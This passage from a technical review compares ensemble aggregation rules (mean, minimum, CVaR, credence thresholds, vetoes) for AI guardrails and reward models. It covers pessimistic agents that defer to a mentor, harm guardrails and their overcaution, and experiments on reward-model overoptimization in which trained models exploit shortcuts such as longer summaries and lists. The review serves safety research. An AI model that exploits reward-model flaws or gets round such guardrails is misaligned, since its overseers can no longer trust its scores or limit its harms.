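To see why d matters, suppose we draw N + 1 members and find the best plan that is acceptable under all of them. In a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, at most d of the members would change this plan if removed. Now we set one member aside at random and optimize for the remaining N. The new plan can be unacceptable under the member we set aside only if that member was one of those d, which has a probability of at most d/(N + 1).

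With 100 sampled members and one adjustable number, the share of objectors in the population averages at most about 1 percent, and is below 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. With ten adjustable numbers, these figures rise to 10 and 15 percent, because the optimizer has more ways to tailor the plan to these particular 100 members. The bound guarantees nothing when adjustable numbers outnumber members, as they do in a neural network with millions of parameters.

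A hard veto over a sample is therefore roughly a credence threshold over the population. A developer who chooses the minimum to avoid picking a threshold still sets one indirectly, through the number of members and the optimizer's freedom.

Bao and colleagues account for the optimizer's freedom to choose among actions by guaranteeing that a whole set of them is acceptable. Their method needs past cases in which the truth is known. For each case, it finds the lowest level of strictness at which every action left in the set was acceptable. With 99 past cases and a permitted error rate of 5 percent, it then uses the 95th lowest of these levels. If the new case is statistically like the past ones, the whole set is acceptable with at least 95 percent probability, so the optimizer may choose any action in it. Bao and colleagues also find that the more common approach, which keeps only the actions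 that are safe for every value in a prediction set, is stricter than necessary and can leave no actions at all. Neither approach works for rival definitions of harm, because no past case shows which definition was right.

### Two permitted actions and a forbidden pair

A credence threshold can allow each of two actions alone but block the pair. Suppose ten members have equal credence, and the rule blocks an action when members with at least 20 percent of the credence reject it. If one member rejects only action X and another rejects only action Y, each action passes, because the member rejecting it has only 10 percent of the credence. If members also reject any pair that includes an action they reject, the two members together have 20 percent, and the rule blocks the pair.

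This is the main argument against thresholds in Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes their example. Two skiers on different paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only shooting a skier will save that skier's ten victims. Killing a deliberate attacker is permissible, but killing someone who is unaware of the danger is absolutely forbidden. If each skier is unaware with an independent probability p, the chance that at least one is unaware is 2p − p². With p = 0.10 and a threshold of 15 percent, shooting either skier is permissible, but shooting both carries a risk of 19 percent and is forbidden. Judging each shot separately would allow two shots that kill both skiers, but would forbid a single shot that kills both.

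Quantiles have the same problem in finance. If two loans default independently, each with a probability of 4 percent, the 5 percent quantile shows no loss on either loan alone. It does show a loss on the two together, because the probability that at least one defaults is 7.8 percent. The quantile therefore fails the addition axiom.

One reply from defenders of thresholds is to apply the threshold to each potential victim separately, so that the two skiers' risks are never added together. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, and Jackson and Smith, in later work, answer that the problem returns when several actions put the same person at risk. Huemer adds that, under such a rule, it is better to expose many people to a risk just below the threshold than one person to a risk just above it.

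Thresholds also seem arbitrary, since it is hard to see why a credence of 0.28 should forbid what 0.27 allows. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose someone may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather go to a game. Suppose also that breaking a promise is worse than any ordinary outcome, and keeping one is better than any. Helping then dominates going to the game exactly when the probability of a promise is at least 0.5. If keeping a promise were instead neutral, helping would dominate only if the promise were certain. Tarsney also replies to the problem of pairs, but calls the reply intuitively imperfect.

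The minimum and CVaR avoid the problem if each member's score for a pair is the sum of its scores for the two actions. The addition axiom then ensures that two actions with non-negative results also have a non-negative result as a pair. But a member's positive score for one action can then offset its negative score for the other, which is unacceptable if violations are absolutely forbidden.

A threshold applied to each action separately can let through a plan that most members of the ensemble reject. This can happen when different members object to different actions, because the objectors' combined credence grows over the plan. It doesn't grow if the same members object each time. For example, if the same two definitions object to every birthday card, the objectors to a hundred cards still hold only 10 percent of the credence. Applying the threshold to the whole plan prevents the problem,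 but someone has to decide where one plan ends and the next begins.

### Can a strict veto allow anything?

The usual objection to strict vetoes is that they forbid nearly everything. Huemer points out that almost any action might break a forgotten promise, so an absolute duty to keep promises, with no tolerance for risk, would make nearly all actions wrong. Courts that required absolute certainty of guilt would never convict anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that driving a friend to the airport is permissible despite the small chance of killing a pedestrian. The Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement, defended such a veto in the seventeenth century, holding that people should avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong.

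A defender of strict vetoes can reply that an ensemble has a limited number of members, and giving each of ten models a veto is much less restrictive than giving one to every conceivable possibility. A developer can also decide in advance what happens when every action is vetoed, such as taking the action with the highest minimum score or asking a person. But doing nothing can be harmful too, so the fallback needs its own assessment.

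Vetoes in robotics are often based on a set of possible states of the world. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) describes a conservative guardrail that allows a robot's action only if it satisfies the safety constraints in every state in the set. When the robot's view is blocked or its information is old, the set grows, and the guardrail can reject an action it would otherwise allow. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes the same trade-off for sets of probability models. A larger set is more likely to include the truth, but the performance it can guarantee is lower.

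### Vetoes for plausible models only

Many proposals therefore give a veto only to models whose credence passes a threshold, and take the minimum score over those models.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), an agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward among these models is highest. If that reward is zero, the agent can't rule out disaster under any policy, so it lets a mentor choose the action. It may also do so when the mentor would do much better according to a model drawn at random from the posterior.

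Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it. For any such event E, they consider a model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no data can separate the two models, so their relative credence stays at its initial value c. If β is high enough to keep the pessimistic model in the set, every policy that would cause E right away has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses a different policy or asks the mentor. With a prior credence of w in the true model, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

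1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

This can require an extreme β. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, a 99 percent guarantee requires that the excluded models hold at most one ten-millionth of the credence. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which in practice can greatly increase the starting credence in the true model.

They also use the mentor to address paralysis. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. But these are long-run results, and they don't limit how long the agent will depend on the mentor. The theorem also covers harmless and beneficial novelties that are simple enough to compute, so a very pessimistic agent will probably leave those to the mentor too.

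Bengio and colleagues (2024) use a different cutoff for theories that predict harm. They also rank the theories by posterior probability, but keep each one that holds at least a fraction f of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Their guardrail blocks an action if any remaining theory gives a probability of harm above a chosen limit. If f is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped, so the highest remaining estimate of harm is never below the true theory's.

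Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent choosing among ten actions, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode. The 1,024 theories had equal prior probabilities, so a 95 percent guarantee requires f to be below 0.00005. With f near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and with f near one, it rejected few and the agent often died. For values in between, the veto had no clear advantage over a guardrail that averaged the harm estimates over the posterior, doing sometimes better and sometimes worse. They list limiting the guardrail's overcaution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as one solution.

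Neither cutoff handles split definitions well. With β = 0.85 or f = 0.1, only the first three definitions are kept, and the birthday card is allowed. If someone splits the first definition into eight versions with a credence of 0.05 each, the fourth definition, with 0.07, moves up to third place. Both methods now keep it, and its veto blocks the card, although nobody's view of the card has changed. Splitting can also remove a veto. At f = 0.05, the fourth definition is kept, but if someone splits it into two versions of 0.035, both versions drop out. Splitting has no effect under the cutoff that Löhr and colleagues use, because that cutoff compares how well each hypothesis fits the data and doesn't use prior credences.

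A cutoff can also be reapplied as evidence comes in. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) removes a hypothesis about a threat once its posterior falls below a threshold, and keeps only the leading hypothesis once its posterior is high enough. Planning becomes less cautious as the set of hypotheses shrinks. But the method never readmits a hypothesis, so a run of misleading observations can permanently remove the correct one.

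Another option is to average over some kinds of uncertainty and give a veto to others. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) separates uncertainty with probabilities from ambiguity that an agent should not average over, and has the agent choose the policy with the best worst case over the ambiguity. For the birthday card, a developer could average over whether the card will arrive but give each definition a veto. The developer would still have to decide which definitions belong on the list.

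*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Bengio's group, proposes a guardrail that uses a single estimate. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. For example, if the probability of harm is 10 percent with the answer and 1 percent without it, the log-odds rise by 2.4. The estimate averages over the possible interpretations of harm, so an interpretation with little credence raises it only slightly and has no veto. The comparison with withholding also avoids some of the paralysis, because risks that exist either way don't count against the answer.

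This guardrail has the problem of pairs on a larger scale, because many answers can each pass while their combined risk is unacceptable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that a safe deployment needs a separate limit on total risk, which developers could divide among the answers as a budget. In the 2024 experiment, a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion was just within the loosest limit tested. If every action carried that risk, an episode of 25 actions would end in an explosion 93 percent of the time.

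## Which rules did better when they were compared in experiments?

No rule has done best in every comparison. When the members are rival estimates of the same thing, the mean has usually done about as well as the cautious rules. The main exception is a study with noisy labels and a very long search. When the members are separate requirements, the cautious rules have helped more clearly. A fair test has to run several rules on the same members, because otherwise a better result may come from better members.

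### Noisy labels and a very long search

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance rule on the same five reward models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The reward models, which had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, learned from these labels. In a second version of the data, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

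The first experiment used best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With clean labels, all three rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance rule) avoided overoptimization and raised the final gold score by up to about 30 percent over the average single member. With flipped labels, the improvement reached about 75 percent, but the gold score eventually declined when the mean was used. It did not decline with the other two rules. The percentages depend on where the gold scale has its zero, so the difference in the shape of the curves is better evidence than the size of the gains.

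The cautious rules did less well in reinforcement learning, where training changes the language model itself. They reduced overoptimization, but removed it only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. With flipped labels, the best coefficient was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the two cautious rules.

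The members' disagreement during training suggests why. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the mean, but only by about 20 percent with the variance rule at λ = 0.1. Training on the mean was evidently moving the model towards answers that some members overrated.

Going from three members to four helped noticeably, and a fifth added little. Most values of λ worked. All five members shared one pretrained model.

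### Human preferences and a shorter search

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got a less encouraging result. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each. They could then compare ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds to ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning seed. A larger reward model, trained on the same kind of data, judged the outputs.

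The table shows how often that judge preferred the selected answer to one from the starting model, for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. The optimizer chose among 64 answers for summarization and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and member size | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Median | Minimum | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 68.5% |
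| Summaries, 770M | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Summaries, 3B | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% | 72.7% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 79.2% | 77.9% | 78.4% | 77.6% | 75.9% |
| Dialogue, 3B | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% | 77.9% |

Every rule beat the single model, and the differences between rules were small. The mean came first and the minimum last in five of the six rows. The more cautious rules beat the mean only with the smallest summarization models, where Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem.

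Noise alone would produce this order. Suppose five members score each answer with independent normal errors whose standard deviation, σ, is the same for every answer. The standard deviation of the combined score's error is then 0.45σ for the mean, about 0.54σ for both the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, and 0.67σ for the minimum. The minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation also give lower scores on average, but the average drop is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. Choosing by a noisier score leads to worse answers, so a cautious rule can beat the mean only if the members disagree more about bad answers than about good ones.

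Hahami and colleagues say instead that the minimum can lose to the mean when the ensemble is too small or its members too correlated, because it discards everything except the lowest score. The results fit the part about discarding information better than the part about correlation. Members with different pretraining seeds are less correlated than members with shared pretraining, yet the minimum trailed the mean by more with them in four of the five cases where it trailed in both kinds of ensemble. For the largest summarization models, the gap was 0.5 points with shared pretraining and 1.7 points with different seeds. The noise explanation predicts this, because less correlated members have more individual error, which makes the lowest of five scores noisier.

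### Why the two studies disagree

The first study optimized much harder than the second. By a standard formula, the KL divergence between best-of-n selection and the original model is ln n − (n − 1)/n or slightly less, which gives 8.4 for 12,500 answers and only 3.2 for 64. Cautious rules guard against rare, badly overrated answers, and a search through 64 candidates finds few of them. The mean may have looked safe in the second study partly because the search stopped at 64.

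Label noise also matters. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimization under any of the three rules in best-of-n selection, so the two studies roughly agree here. The more cautious rules showed an advantage once a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. Human labels are noisy too, but they can also contain consistent preferences for things like length, which random flips don't reproduce.

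Reinforcement learning moves the model much further than best-of-64 does, so it would be the natural way to settle the disagreement, but Eisenstein and colleagues report no reinforcement learning runs with the minimum. For the other three rules, they report models trained roughly to convergence at several strengths of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the next table, the ensemble members are the smallest dialogue models, and each figure is the larger judge's average score for the trained model's answers.

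| Members and rule | Drift penalty 0.05 | Drift penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, median | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |
| Pretraining seeds, median | 1.66 | 1.17 |

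Halving the penalty lets the model drift further, and the judge's score fell in every row when this was done. It fell least for ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds. Subtracting a standard deviation helped a little when the members shared their pretraining and hurt when they did not, so these results don't consistently show that more caution helps. The ensembles with different pretraining did better under all three rules.

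Training to convergence may also have made the second study's results look worse. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score during runs of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a model partway through such a run may not be the best possible at its distance from the starting model, so they trained a separate model to convergence for each penalty.

### Errors that every member made

Ensemble members shared some failures in the second study. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways the trained models' outputs had drifted far from anything in the preference data. After training on summarization, summaries were about twice as long, and so was the longest passage copied from the source. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leaves fewer claims that could be wrong. These changes occurred whether the model was trained on one member's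 score or on the mean of all five.

In dialogue, about 8 percent of the answers in the preference data were lists, and raters had not favored them. After training, lists made up about half of the answers for three of the five members and for the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues plotted these drifts only for the mean. A cautious rule might have reduced the number of lists somewhat, since two members apparently rewarded them less. It could have done little to improve the summaries, because all the members rewarded the same shortcut.

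The judge can make the same mistakes as the ensemble members. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced the larger reward model they used as a judge with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data, they found more overoptimization in the reinforcement-learning runs. The ensembles still beat single models, but a judge trained on the members' data probably leads to an underestimate of how often all the members are wrong together.

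### Five judges on school mathematics

Exact answers avoid the need for such a judge. Afrin and Shihab had five models judge solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and counted a selected solution as good only if its final answer was correct. A small language model wrote 32 solutions per problem. On 120 test problems, the rules chose this many correct solutions:

| Rule | Correct out of 120 |
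|---|---|
| Best single judge | 9 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the judges' errors correlate | 13 |
| CARE, which models hidden causes of shared error | 11 |

A perfect selector would have found 44. The minimum beat the mean by one problem, which is too small a difference to show that either rule is better. Afrin and Shihab found that using five judges instead of one did help, by 2.8 percentage points on average over all five possible single judges, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

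The experiments also measured how far the combined score overstated the quality of the selected solution. Every rule except the one based on error correlations overstated it more than the mean did, including the minimum and the disagreement penalty.

The small model solved only about 3 percent of the problems per attempt, so many prompts had no correct solution for any rule to find. A stronger model would give the rules more chances to differ.

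### Separate criteria instead of rival estimates

Montero and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the mean, minimum, variance penalty and soft minimum. They trained Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria, and repeated each run with five seeds. A language model judged whether each answer met each criterion. Every 50 steps, they tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with their own scoring criteria. The table gives each rule's best score during training, followed by its score after 300 steps.

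| Rule | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 1 | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.222, 0.153 |
| Soft minimum, t from 0.5 to 2 | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |

The soft minimum kept most of its best score to the end of training at all three model sizes, while each of the other rules nearly collapsed by then for at least one size. Its lead over them was less clear. The minimum matched its best score at 3B, and the variance penalty was slightly ahead on both measures at 7B. At 14B, the soft minimum's lead over the minimum was within the variation between seeds.

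The two adjustable rules had an advantage at 7B because Montero and colleagues tuned them on HealthBench itself, in single runs of that size. The chosen soft-minimum schedule finished at 0.204 in its tuning run but averaged 0.152 over five seeds, so part of its apparent advantage was luck. The settings were carried over unchanged to 3B and 14B, so the comparisons at those sizes are fairer. Later comparisons of reward-model ensembles have a similar problem. For example, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tries three values of λ for the variance rule, while the minimum has no setting to tune.

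The mean did poorly partly because of how the scores were prepared. The mean in the table standardizes each criterion before averaging. A plain weighted sum of the raw scores reached a best score of 0.213 at 7B, almost level with the soft minimum, though it also fell to 0.035 by the end. In a single 7B run, a mean that applied the criteria's priority weights after standardizing finished at 0.213, slightly above the soft minimum's 0.204. Good weights may therefore provide some of the benefit of a cautious rule.

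The rules performed almost equally well on a second task, where models learned to call software tools and had only two rewards, one for correct calls and one for correct format. With 3B-parameter models, the variance penalty averaged 81.4 percent, the mean 80.7 and the soft minimum 80.4, and scores varied by about 0.4 points between runs. Models trained with the soft minimum learned the format faster.

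To test the effect of an unreliable criterion, Montero and colleagues took the one that the 3B model met least often and flipped each of its labels with probability 0.5, which made them random. The criterion's weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share under the soft minimum and 2.10 times under the minimum. Under the mean, it stays at an equal share. The weight probably rose because standardizing gives rarer failures lower scores, and the random labels made failures on this criterion rarer.

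The extra weight did no measurable harm, as HealthBench scores changed by less than 0.01 under all three rules. But the errors were independent from one answer to the next, so the model had nothing consistent to exploit. A judge with a consistent bias, such as always favoring long answers, could do more damage.

The members in these experiments are different requirements that a good answer should all meet, so a low score on one is usually a real failing, however high the other scores are. When members are rival estimates of a single quality, a low score may simply be wrong. The medical results therefore support caution when the aim is to keep high scores on some criteria from hiding low scores on others, but they are weaker evidence about which rule works best under uncertainty about a single goal.

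*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) is one of the few comparisons that include a quantile. It tests a lower quantile alongside a weighted sum, the minimum, a soft minimum and a penalty for uncertainty, but it too combines separate objectives, so the same limit applies.

### Simulators that share a blind spot

Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, compared cautious rules on the design of genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that act like logic gates in a cell. A simulator that needs little compute ranks the designs, and more detailed simulators score the winner. The regret is how far the winner falls short of the best design, on a scale from 0 for the best design to 1 for the worst. Flynn scored every design in the space, so these regrets are exact within it.

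The ensemble consisted of copies of the low-compute simulator with slightly different parameters. Flynn applied CVaR, a mean-variance rule and a third rule that guards against shifts in the distribution of scores, each at several levels of caution. Of the 608 selections, 61 had lower regret than the design selected with the original simulator, 137 had higher regret and 410 had the same regret. For the largest library of genes, none of the 152 selections differed from the original one, because the same design scored best in every copy.

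The cautious rules failed because disagreement among the copies was barely correlated with error. Across 28 combinations of circuit and test, the median absolute rank correlation between the spread of the copies' scores and the true shortfall was 0.094, and the absolute correlation exceeded 0.3 in only four. The fast simulator leaves out the burden that a circuit places on the cell's growth, and changing its parameters doesn't add it, so every copy shares this omission.

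The count of 608 also mixes two effects, because it compares cautious ensembles with a single simulator. Flynn separates these into the switch from one simulator to the ensemble's mean and the further switch from the mean to a cautious rule. The switch to the mean had the larger effect in 153 of the 178 selections whose regret changed by more than 0.05. The switch to a cautious rule changed regret by more than 0.05 on its own in 86 of the 608 selections.

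In a separate experiment, search algorithms directly optimized each rule's combined score from eight simulators. In the next table, 0 means that the search did as well as the design with the best score from the low-compute simulator, a negative result means that it did worse, and 1 means that it found the best design. Each figure is the average of 40 runs.

| Objective | Yeast, growth | Yeast, signal quality | E. coli, growth | E. coli, signal quality |
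|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single simulator | 0.01 | −0.72 | −0.72 | 0.16 |
| Mean | 0.07 | −1.01 | −1.93 | 0.15 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.12 | −2.48 | −2.12 | 0.11 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.15 | −3.50 | −1.98 | 0.06 |

The CVaR row is in effect a test of the minimum, because the CVaR level of 0.05 is below 1/8, the credence of each simulator. The same may be true of some of the 608 selections, if they used similarly small ensembles. The mean beat both cautious rules in three of the four columns. In the remaining column, growth in yeast, the minimum did best but recovered only 15 percent of the achievable gain.

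Rescoring some designs with a more accurate simulator worked far better than any of these rules. Flynn used 34 percent of a fixed budget to rescore the less accurate simulator's top designs, which cut the average excess regret from 0.305 to 0.016. Flynn chose the 34 percent using the same data, so the result somewhat overstates the benefit. But rescoring beat relying on the less accurate simulator alone in 330 of 360 cases.

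### The rule or the members?

Only Eisenstein and colleagues varied both the rule and the diversity of the ensemble members in a way that allows a direct comparison of their effects. In best-of-n selection, which of the two made more difference depended on the task. The table covers the two larger model sizes. The first column of figures shows the gain from using different pretraining seeds, averaged over the four rules. The second shows the difference between the best and worst rules within the more diverse ensemble.

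| Task and member size | Gain from different pretraining | Best rule minus worst rule |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 770M | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Summaries, 3B | 2.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Dialogue, 770M | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Dialogue, 3B | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |

For summaries, even the worst rule with diverse members beat the best rule with members that shared their pretraining. For dialogue, the rule mattered more than diversity, and the mean did best. Under reinforcement learning with the smallest dialogue models, diversity again mattered more than the rule. The robot experiments with value networks also suggest that diversity matters, since 50 networks trained to disagree about unfamiliar actions performed as well as 500 ordinary ones.

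Adding models doesn't guarantee diversity, even if they come from different developers. In another test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that the average of four judges was only about as precise as the average of 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. They measured those errors against another learned judge. Its mistakes look like errors that all four share, so the true correlation may be lower.

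None of the experiments with reward models or language-model judges tests CVaR separately from the minimum. With five members, the two differ only when the CVaR level is above 0.2. The experiments also don't test the minimum on human preference data with the kind of long search in which Coste and colleagues found it useful. A study would fill both gaps if it compared CVaR, the minimum and the mean on the same diverse reward models, using human labels and thousands of candidate answers per prompt.
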